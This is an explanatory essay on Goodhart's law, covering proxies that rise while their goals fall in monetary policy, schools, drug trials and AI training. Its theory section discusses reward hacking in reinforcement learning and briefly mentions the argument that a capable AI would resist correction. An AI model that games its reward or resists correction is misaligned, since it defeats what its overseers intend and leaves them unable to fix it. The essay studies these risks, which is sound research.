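# When performance metrics improve while the intended goal is lost

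## What it means for a metric to improve while its aim is lost

Organizations rely on numbers that stand in for things they cannot easily measure. A school that wants to educate children records their test scores, and a government that wants its citizens to live well tracks gross domestic product. Such numbers often start out as reasonable guides, but once people or algorithms try to raise them, they can keep improving while the things they stand for stay flat or get worse. Economists, social scientists and AI researchers have all described this problem, mostly as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

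Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the step count as an example of a simplified stand-in, because steps are easy to count and health is hard to measure. Suppose a company wants healthier employees and hands out wrist trackers. Healthier employees are the *aim*, meaning what the people in charge want. The daily step count is the *metric*, or *proxy*, the number that takes the place of the hard-to-measure aim. When the company starts paying a bonus for 10,000 steps a day, the count becomes a *target*, a metric with rewards, penalties or automatic optimization attached. *Optimization pressure* is how hard people or algorithms push on the metric, and a large bonus creates more of it than a mention in the newsletter. Some employees will resort to *gaming*, which means raising the metric by actions that do nothing for the aim, such as shuffling around the kitchen at night in tiny steps.

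Suppose a doctor examines the staff once a year, and nobody is rewarded for good results. The examination is an *independent check*, which is a measurement of the aim that differs from the metric and that nobody is rewarded for improving. If the step count rises while the doctor finds the staff no healthier, or less healthy, there is a *divergence* between the metric and the aim.

### The original statements

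Goodhart formulated his law about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, several central banks, including Britain's, tried to control inflation by steering a monetary aggregate, which is a measure of the total money in an economy. Some aggregates count only notes and coins, while others include certain bank deposits. Each country picked the aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, first presented at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart (1984) reviewed Britain's troubled experience after a change of policy in 1971. His law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, use the same wording for algorithms that score borrowers.

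Part of the mechanism is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, according to a popular reference book that McIntyre (2000) quotes. If the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, money can move into another kind that the aggregate leaves out.

In his later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. He recalls that the old relationships had broken down in many countries by 1975, and grants that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. This suggests that targeting contributed to the breakdown, but doesn't prove it. The central banks had chosen those aggregates for their unusually steady past, and some of that steadiness was probably luck, so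 they were likely to become less steady even if no one had targeted them.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the audit of British universities, which faced growing national scrutiny of their teaching, research and administration. Her restatement followed an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* traces the sentence to a passage on examination results, where she argued that once everybody expects a good degree, having one no longer does much to distinguish one student from another.

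The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar law by the mid-1970s, arguably before Goodhart. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) discusses how a government can find out whether its social programmes work. Campbell presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and a journal republished it as Campbell (1979). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

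Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, but one of his comparisons isolates the role of pressure. In Chicago, elaborate precautions surrounded the counting of votes and very few surrounded the census, yet people trusted only the census. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had rarely been used for political decisions, so hardly anyone had a reason to corrupt them.

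The statements by Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell are less alike than their reputation suggests. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities and leaves open whether anyone ends up worse off. Strathern's is about a measure losing its value as information. Only Campbell's adds that the activity itself suffers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms behind the law into four types, and covers both possibilities when it describes the point at which further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". Showing that optimization was harmful, destroying some of what the organization had before it began, takes more evidence than showing that it only wasted effort.

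### Four situations behind one rising line

Suppose the company with the trackers has four offices, and in each one the average count rises from 6,000 to 10,000 steps a day over a year. The managers' dashboard shows four identical lines.

| Situation | What the staff did | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | People who used to sit all day began walking to work | Better health |
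| Improvement that has stopped helping | People who were already fit added an evening walk | No change |
| Improvement while the aim worsens | People gave up swimming, which the tracker ignores, and walked on injured knees | Worse health |
| Falsified figures | People strapped the trackers to their dogs | No change |

An auditor who compared the records with what employees did would detect the problem in the case of the dogs, but not in the office with the injured knees, where every recorded step took place. A metric can therefore diverge from its aim even when its figures are accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate outright manipulation with a teacher who alters grades. The pupils learn neither more nor less, but the grades become useless as a measure of learning, or less useful if the teacher alters only a few.

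A single organization can also pass through these situations in turn. Neth imagines a university department that maximizes its publication count as a proxy for successful research. At first the count and the research improve together. But the researchers have limited time, and the count doesn't measure originality or significance, so they eventually neglect both and submit variations of the same paper. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse. A dean who tested the metric in the early years would have found it sound, much as the central banks found their aggregates sound before adopting them.

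Campbell collected real cases of the harmful kind. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, they held quick interviews that did little for the job seekers. When it rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Soviet planners had the same problem in industry. A nail factory with a quota by weight would make its largest nails, and one with a quota by number would make its smallest. Replacing one metric with another may only change which part of the aim is neglected.

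### Why a falling number gets attention and a rising one does not

If the average had fallen to 4,000 steps, somebody at head office would have asked why, because a fall contradicts the plan and some manager has to account for it. A rise is expected, so nobody has a reason to look further, even though it is weak evidence that the plan is working. All four offices produce the same rise, so a manager who sees only that rise has learned almost nothing about which of the four she is running. Successful gaming seldom produces a fall, so an organization that investigates only falls will miss most of it.

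The people who set a target may also prefer not to find out whether its aim has been met. Goodhart notes that authorities often feel an incentive to show that they have met their targets, and that they may hold back from acting on manipulation they see so that they can claim success. Campbell describes a related pressure on American administrators. Launching a programme takes so much effort that its advocates exaggerate what it will do, and evaluating the programme then means evaluating the people who run it. Even a good programme falls short of such promises, so its directors have reason to fear an honest measurement.

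### Who is misled

The people in an organization rarely all believe the same thing, so a metric may mislead some of them and not others. In the office with the dogs, the employees know exactly what is going on. In the office with the injured knees, they may not, because they feel diligent, see congratulations on the tracker, and lose fitness gradually. Much ordinary behaviour falls between these two cases. Radix UK's *Big data* observes that front-line staff learn how to make the numbers look better without necessarily learning how to fake them. People who do this know that the figures overstate their performance, but may have little idea by how much.

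A manager one level up may know the truth, or suspect it and avoid asking. She may also have stopped distinguishing the metric from the aim, which researchers in management accounting call *surrogation*. Their stock example is a manager responsible for raising customer satisfaction who comes to believe, without anyone lying to her, that the survey score is customer satisfaction. The board usually sees averages that managers have prepared, and investors and the public see whatever the board releases, so the people furthest from the work depend most on the metric and are least able to test it.

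When a metric improves while its aim is lost, some people may know this while others don't. Some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Campbell, drawing on Jerome Skolnick's fieldwork, reports that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, and that the sentence got lighter the more he confessed to. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. The burglar knew whether his confession was true, and the police had reason to doubt it, but a citizen reading the clearance rate would have concluded that the police were solving more crimes.

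Gaming can continue even when the metric deceives no one. Hennessy and Goodhart model a statistician, who could be working for a lender, with a formula fitted to past data that no one had manipulated. The formula gives some characteristic of the applicant a weight *β*. Future applicants can inflate that characteristic by an amount *a*, at a cost to themselves of (*c*/2)*a*², where a higher *c* means inflation is more costly. An applicant does best by choosing *a* = *β*/*c*, which raises the predicted outcome by *β*²/*c* and leaves the real outcome unchanged. A naive lender believes the higher prediction. A lender who knows *c* subtracts *β*²/*c* from every score and predicts as well as before, but applicants keep inflating because anyone who stopped would now score too low. The correction requires the lender to know the cost of manipulation, which in this version of the model is the same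 for every applicant, and real lenders can seldom count on either condition.

How anyone could later establish that the aim was lost also depends on who knew at the time. If the staff knew, there may be messages, complaints and witnesses. If nobody knew, someone has to measure whether the aim was met.

### Why a divergence needs an independent check

In Texarkana, around 1970, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score improved. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the answers to questions from the final test. According to Campbell, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that one test.

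The reply has some logical force. If the aim is the metric, the two cannot diverge, and the contractors had delivered what they promised. Most observers thought the affair scandalous, presumably because they thought the aim was for children to know more. Showing a divergence therefore requires stating the aim without mentioning the metric, and then measuring that aim separately, because a rise in the metric fits all four situations equally well. In the police departments, too, an officer could fail to record a citizen's complaint, and the evasion was hard to detect because no independent record of complaints existed.

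A check can stop being independent. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers are teaching normally for general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal. The same test could therefore be a useful check in one school and a corrupted target in another. No check measures the aim perfectly. The company doctor's examination is also a proxy for health, but it helps because it misses different things than the step count does and because nobody is trying to score well on it. It also doesn't show why health declined. The cause might have been a bad winter, just as the oil shock might have upset Goodhart's monetary relationships. Comparing offices with and without the bonus would help show whether the bonus was to blame.

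Researchers have obtained independent checks in different ways, and the strength of the evidence varies with the method. A randomized medical trial can follow patients until they recover or die, regardless of their laboratory values, and a school can give a second exam with nothing at stake. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, investigators could examine the accounts behind a much-praised sales ratio. Facebook's own staff could compare engagement, meaning actions such as commenting and sharing, with users' survey answers, and outside researchers can alter a feed and question the people who read it. In AI training experiments, researchers plan the check from the start by holding back a score that the system never optimizes directly. Records of AI products in everyday use are messier, because somebody has to compare users' approval, or the volume of code, with what happened afterwards. For AI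 test scores, evaluators can try new questions that a model has not seen. There is no agreed check for a whole society, so the claim that AI could repeat the pattern on that scale rests more on argument than on measurement.

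## Theory of when raising a proxy lowers the goal

An independent check can show that a metric has diverged from its aim. To work out when to expect this, economists, statisticians and AI researchers have built mathematical models. In most of them, someone cares about a quantity that depends on many things but pursues a simpler one. The models differ in what separates the two quantities, and in whether the aim gets worse or only stops improving.

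### Four mechanisms

The four types of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish differ in what breaks the link between metric and aim.

*Regressional* failures come from noise, and every inexact metric is subject to them. If a metric equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest scorers selects for both ability and luck, so they are on average worse than their scores suggest. The employee with the most steps on a given Tuesday is probably fitter than average, but probably also walked more than usual that day.

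*Extremal* failures happen when a relationship that held in ordinary conditions breaks down in unusual ones. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds faster than they can handle, so a formula that links their readings to storm damage could work for years and then underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

In *causal* failures, the intervention itself changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A developer who uses wind measurements to choose a site for windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. The measurements and the developer's understanding of them were correct until the windmills were built.

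*Adversarial* failures involve other people with their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Not all of these mechanisms lower the goal. The cobra bounty supposedly left India with more cobras than before, but regressional error alone doesn't make things worse if the noise is normally distributed. The top scorers do less well than expected, but they are still better than average, so choosing them still helps.

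### A metric that leaves out something people value

Raising a metric can lower the goal when the metric omits part of the goal and that part competes for resources with the part it measures. Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between mathematics (*x*) and music (*y*), so *x* + *y* = 10. The value of the timetable is ln(*x*) + ln(*y*), so each extra hour of a subject adds less value than the one before. The metric counts only *x*.

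| Mathematics (the metric) | Music | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | -0.01 |

Between two and five hours of mathematics, the metric and the value rise together, which is why people come to trust the metric. After five hours, each hour of music lost reduces the value by more than the extra hour of mathematics adds. But a timetable with eight hours of mathematics has the same value as one with two, so a comparison with the original two-hour timetable would show a gain until mathematics passed eight hours. An inspector would have to measure the value several times during the increase to notice that it had been falling since five hours.

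*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a general version. In its model, a person wants more of every attribute of the world, but resources are limited and increasing any attribute uses more of them. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot improves the proxy for as long as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every uncounted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts.

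This alone may do little harm, since the uncounted attributes may not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called *compactness*. Roughly, a change that continues far enough in any direction must either exhaust the resources or push the person's utility below any given level. If this holds and an uncounted attribute can fall far enough, optimization eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the proxy counts. They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimizing any two of the four first raises the total value, then eventually lowers it below where it began.

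Neth has two objections to compactness. First, it makes the theorem depend on how low the uncounted attributes can go, which is a fact about the world that the theorem doesn't establish. If the law guaranteed three hours of music, the school would stop at seven hours of mathematics with a value of 3.04, which is better than the 2.77 it started with. Second, compactness excludes any scale of value that has a worst possible score, although proxies can do harm on such scales too. If an S-shaped curve maps the four values in the table to a range from 0 to 1, they become 0.94, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.50, so value still rises and then falls, even though it can't fall below 0.

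He replaces compactness with two simpler conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable state keeps at least one uncounted attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some uncounted attribute is above its minimum today, and every state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing. The school with the three-hour guarantee satisfies Minimal Balance because its best timetable has five hours of music. A school that starts with eight hours of music does not satisfy Actual Balance, because it gains by raising mathematics to seven hours, even though stopping at five would be better.

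Neth's conditions are easier to apply than compactness because they depend on how outcomes are ranked, not on their exact values. A head teacher could judge whether a school with no music would be worse than the present one without putting a number on either. But she would have to think of music first, and metrics often omit an attribute because nobody thought of it.

### Workers and treatments

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a *multitask* model of the same competition for resources in employment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites it as a close relative of the problem of specifying an AI's reward. In the model's simplest form, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and curiosity, which it doesn't. How tired she gets depends only on her total effort. On a fixed salary,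 she is willing to do a reasonable amount of work and has no reason to neglect either task. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, however small, moving an hour from curiosity to basic skills earns her money without tiring her more, so she spends all her hours on basic skills.

The best bonus may therefore be zero, even though the test measures basic skills accurately and teachers respond to money. This result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach curiosity, a bonus for basic skills could improve both. The result also depends on the teacher doing some work without a bonus, because a bonus can't draw effort away from teaching curiosity if the teacher would otherwise do nothing. Where the tasks do compete, an employer can also split the job, paying one person a bonus for the measurable work and another a salary for the rest.

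Medical statisticians study a failure called the *surrogate paradox*, which requires neither competition for effort nor extreme pressure. A *surrogate* is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival. The paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate but harms patients, even though patients with better surrogate values generally do better. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and each point of reduction adds a month of life, but the drug also damages the heart, which shortens life by 15 months. The drug improves patients' readings but shortens their lives by five months overall.

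Side effects are only one reason a drug can improve a surrogate reading without improving survival. General health may produce both good readings and long lives, so correcting the reading may not help anyone. Or the drug may improve readings in one group of patients while survival depends on readings in another. A strong correlation between the surrogate and survival doesn't rule out any of these, and drug trials have found that even a standard dose can do harm.

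### Errors with heavy tails

Other researchers treat the gap between metric and aim as random error, without asking what the metric omits. They write *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the metric, *G* is the aim and *ξ* is the error. Optimization means keeping only the candidates (such as job applicants, policies or versions of an AI model) with the highest *M*.

The outcome depends on the *tails* of the distributions, or how quickly very large values become improbable. Huge errors are rare under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as a power law, but much more common than under a normal distribution, where they almost never happen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases, at first assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

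Suppose a candidate's score is its aim, which lies between 0 and 1, plus an error, and the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^(−2.5). To score above 5, a worthless candidate needs an error above 5 and a perfect candidate needs one above 4, which is about 1.75 times as likely. To score above 50, they need errors above 50 and 49, and the perfect candidate is only about 1.05 times as likely to succeed. Nearly all scores that high are due to large errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average aim among the chosen candidates first rises and then falls back to the average under random choice.

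An error with an exponential distribution has a lighter tail, and the perfect candidate's advantage stays constant however high the bar is set. The average aim levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. If both aim and error are normally distributed, the average aim keeps rising, although the metric very slowly loses its ability to rank the top candidates. If both follow power laws, the metric works extremely well when the aim has the heavier tail, but selection eventually does harm when the error has the heavier tail.

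In the harmful case with an independent error, strict selection loses its earlier gains but leaves the average of the aim no lower than random choice would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that the aim can fall without limit requires the error to depend on the aim, with the heaviest tails where the aim is worst. This might happen if the worst-run companies also overstated their profits most wildly. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the aim, so someone who checked only its average and spread would not notice the problem.

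El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much its past recommendations shape what users want. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the metric and the aim had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the aim, while the setting with the highest metric scored 986. They present this only as a suggestive example, but it shows that a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the setting with the highest metric will do well on the aim.

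How the error relates to the goal can matter as much as how large the error gets, so heavier tails are not always worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. With normal distributions, and a goal that varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit as the proxy rises. But in one of the paper's heavy-tailed examples, where large errors go together with low values of the goal, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

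Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to general-purpose AI. They argue that the harmful case is a plausible default, because human preferences are complicated and the error can grow in any of the many directions that a training objective leaves open. They also argue that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing the error's tail, which would require a mathematical description of the aim. They conclude that optimization needs a limit fixed on principle.

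Their claim about the breaking point is better supported than their claim about the default. The theorems cover a handful of distributions, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring tails in real applications to future work. Even if nobody can predict the breaking point, someone measuring the goal during training might notice soon after it passes. Maier and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because they expect a sufficiently capable AI to resist correction by then. That expectation comes from separate arguments about AI self-preservation, not from the results on tails.

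### Rewards that no policy can exploit

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues studied whether a designer could find a simplified metric that never improves when the goal gets worse. They worked on *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They call two rewards *unhackable* if no change of policy, meaning the AI's way of choosing actions, raises one while lowering the other. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes their finding that, apart from trivial cases, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. A proxy simplified in a way that changes this ranking can therefore rise under some change of policy while the goal falls.

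The condition is strict because it covers every policy the AI could adopt, including ones that choose at random. A designer who restricts the AI to a few options may well find a simpler proxy that is safe for those options. The result also shows only that a harmful change exists, not whether training would find it.

In 2024, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues offered a geometric account of how training can raise a proxy while lowering the goal. They represent a policy by how often it leads the AI to take each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a shape with flat faces, and each reward increases in a fixed direction across it. In a two-dimensional example, the proxy is *x*, the goal is *x* + 2*y*, and the policies are the points with *x* + *y* ≤ 4 and neither coordinate below zero. An AI that starts at (0, 2) moves straight toward higher *x* until it reaches the edge at (2,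 2), and the goal rises from 4 to 6. To increase *x* further, it has to move along the edge to (4, 0), and the goal falls back to 4.

Unlike in the school example, the aim here doesn't have diminishing returns. Both rewards are linear functions with fixed weights, and the reversal happens only because the AI reaches a limit. The difference between the two rewards hardly matters until the AI can no longer improve everything at once.

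### Catastrophic outcomes

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about human preferences a very capable AI would need to be safe. They consider rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the AI achieves it. As a benchmark, they compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. One moves at random, falls over and does nothing useful or harmful. The other is superintelligent and pursues a random goal, so it rearranges the world into something nobody would want. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold between the values of the two robots' outcomes.

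They prove that to stay above the threshold, the reward must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the designer's preferences. *D* is how far the threshold lies above what the random goal would achieve, and *p* is the probability that a capable AI would bring about the most attainable single outcome if it tried. When every particular outcome is hard to attain, *p* is tiny and the requirement is large, because the designer has to identify many acceptable outcomes.

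Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether the requirement is impossibly large. With a threshold of 0.5, a random-goal benchmark of 0.01 and a *p* of one in a million, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive figures for an AI that writes software by supposing that each outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the list must contain millions or billions of outcomes.

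Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences aren't like that. Someone who learns that people in a town disliked one blackout can guess how they would feel about the next. An extension lets the AI generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays large if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. But the AI still can't generalize between groups, and they leave a fuller treatment to later work. The theorem therefore shows one way competence can cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't establish that actual AI systems meet its conditions.

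### When optimizing a proxy is safe

A proxy is safe to maximize if the choice that maximizes it also maximizes the goal. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy counts only *y*, and a unit of *x* takes the same resources as a unit of *y*. Putting all the resources into *y* maximizes both the proxy and the true value, even though the proxy ignores *x*. But to know that a proxy is safe in this way, a manager has to know roughly how much the ignored attribute matters.

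Another approach is to protect the attributes that the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds those attributes constant, and the proxy values the others as the person does, every gain on the proxy is a gain for the person. They admit that it's hard to tell a robot to leave a large and unknown set of things alone. They also analyse a version in which the person keeps replacing the proxy as circumstances change. Neth objects that their method for choosing the next proxy requires measurements of every attribute and of how much each matters, and someone with those measurements would hardly need a proxy.

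Limiting optimisation pressure is the most general remedy. Marklund and colleagues prove *Goldilocks' Law*, which states that even a reward with very little information about the designer's preferences can be better than doing nothing, if the AI stays close enough to harmless default behaviour. The proof shows that a suitable reward and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them.

Aouad and colleagues come closer to a usable rule. In their model, an AI learns a proxy from *N* human comparisons between pairs of answers, and *K* measures how far training may move the AI from its original behaviour. The most it can gain on the true reward grows with the square root of *K* or of the logarithm of *N*, whichever is smaller. A developer should therefore increase *K* only about as fast as the logarithm of *N*, since further movement adds risk without raising this limit. More data raises the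 limit very slowly, and doubling the limit imposed by a thousand comparisons would take roughly a trillion comparisons.

Neth suggests a simpler policy of maximizing the best available proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better one. This doesn't require measuring the goal exactly, but it does require an independent check of whether the goal is going up or down.

### What the theorems leave out about institutions

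Most of these results describe what happens when optimization continues without limit, and Neth points out that they don't show how quickly an organization reaches that point. A hospital or bank might improve both the metric and the goal for decades, or raising the metric might lower the goal from the day the organization adopts it. The theorems also assume that more of one good thing always leaves fewer resources for the others. But real organizations waste time and money, and if pressure on a metric reduces that waste, the metric can rise without the loss of anything valuable. This is probably why many targets work well at first.

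The omitted-attribute theorem also assumes honest records. In the school example, *x* is always the true number of hours of mathematics, so the model excludes a teacher who writes "mathematics" on the timetable and shows films, although Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category covers this case. Most of the models also assume one well-defined aim, but a school's parents, teachers and inspectors may disagree about how much music is worth, and so about whether the timetable got worse.

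None of the theorems includes anyone whose job is to notice when raising the proxy starts to lower the goal. The optimizer pursues the proxy, and a mathematician outside the model compares the result with the goal. In an institution, that comparison often falls to people who, like Campbell's programme directors, have reason to fear its outcome. Neth adds that an organization may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimizing even when its proxy is failing, but his model excludes those reasons.

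## Trials and audits in medicine, schools and hospitals

Researchers in medicine and education can sometimes measure both a metric and its intended goal in the same people. The effects of hospital targets are harder to check, and researchers still disagree about some of them.

### Two drugs that improved the readings

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death, and in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. If the beats could set off a fatal rhythm, fewer of them should mean fewer deaths. A heart monitor could confirm that a drug had suppressed the beats, but it was much harder to tell whether patients lived longer. Earlier studies had been too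 small to settle the question, according to Wiki Journal Club, a website that summarizes medical trials.

After an encouraging pilot study, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a full test, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an entry in a database of trials, describes the design. Doctors at 27 centres first gave patients the drugs openly to find out whose beats they suppressed. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew who had which. Because the drugs had already succeeded on the metric in these patients, any deaths among those taking them could not be blamed on a failure to suppress the beats.

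In April 1989 the organizers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Clinician (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients on the drugs. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

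A doctor with 30 such patients would have seen, on average, one death in those ten months without the drugs and two or three with them. She would hardly have noticed the difference, especially since everyone knew these patients were at risk. She would also have had 30 reassuring heart monitor readings, none of them the result of gaming.

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but the organizers eventually stopped that too. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and review, more patients died on moricizine even though it suppressed the beats. These results come from people who had recently had heart attacks, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, warns that doctors have applied them to other heart conditions that the trial didn't test.

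A trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL or "good" cholesterol, had a similar outcome. Patients with low HDL have more heart attacks even when a statin has brought their LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, under control, so raising HDL seemed likely to help. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports on 15,067 patients taking a statin, half of whom were randomly assigned to take torcetrapib as well. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, as NEJM Clinician notes, and LDL had fallen by about a quarter. But 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 on the statin alone, and major cardiovascular events were about 25% more common. The trial ended after a median follow-up of 550 days instead of the planned four and a half years.

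Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, but patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). That counts against blood pressure as the explanation for the deaths. The investigators also suspected a rise in the hormone aldosterone, or the drug's basic mechanism, but reached no firm conclusion. So the trial doesn't prove that raising HDL is harmful in itself. Both trials are examples of the surrogate paradox, and in both the death counts were convincing before anyone could explain them.

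### How an audit test works

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, explains the equivalent problem in schools with an imaginary vocabulary test. In *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008), a magazine publisher wants to hire interns with large vocabularies. She can't test every word they know, so she picks 40 words of moderate difficulty, and the scores rank the applicants reasonably well. Then somebody intercepts the applicants on their way in and teaches them those 40 words. Nearly everyone scores well. The test is sound and the applicants do know the 40 words, but their scores are no longer a good measure of vocabulary. Koretz calls this *score inflation*, a rise in scores without a matching rise in the skill the test is meant to measure.

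Teachers can inflate scores in two ways without cheating. One is *reallocation*, moving time to the material that the test emphasizes. Suppose algebra and geometry matter equally, but algebra makes up 80% of the state test. A class starts with 50% mastery of each. Its teacher shifts time to algebra, and mastery rises to 70% in algebra but falls to 30% in geometry. The state test score rises from 50 to 62, while average mastery stays at 50%. The other way is *coaching*, which exploits incidental features of the test. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes a preparation book that has pupils memorize common side lengths of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. Pupils can then answer questions on Pythagoras' theorem without understanding it, so coaching can exaggerate their knowledge even of the material on the test.

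To detect inflation, researchers compare trends on the high-stakes test and an *audit test*, a second test of similar skills that carries little or no reward. In the example, an audit test with equal amounts of algebra and geometry would stay at 50. American researchers often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover many topics, and outsiders usually administer it. Pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count, but this affects the trend only if their effort changes over time.

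The method can't distinguish score inflation from a legitimate difference in what the two tests cover. If a state teaches more statistics and NAEP contains little of it, scores on the state test will legitimately rise faster than NAEP scores. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, therefore consider the simple comparison useful only when the gap between the trends is very large.

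### Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or penalized schools mainly for changes in their scores on a new test that went beyond multiple-choice questions. Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether the gains were real in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread, so researchers can use it to compare tests with different scales. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores had not risen at all over the same period. In mathematics, the gains on the state test were roughly four times those on NAEP.

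Many Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. In the newspaper Education Week (2008), Koretz counted Kentucky among the most serious cases of score inflation on record, even though the state had built the test around its own teaching standards, which many people expected to prevent inflation. Such a test can still leave out much that is worth knowing, even if all its questions are worthwhile.

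Scores on the Texas state test rose so much that people called the gains the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the state test with NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the pupils' racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, about as much as in the country as a whole. The gap between white and black pupils shrank considerably on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

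Texan pupils did get somewhat better at reading, but the state test exaggerated how much. In fourth-grade mathematics, their NAEP scores rose substantially, by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, and faster than the national average, though the state test showed a still larger gain. The state test may also have made the racial gap look narrower than it was, because pupils already at the top of its range could not score any higher.

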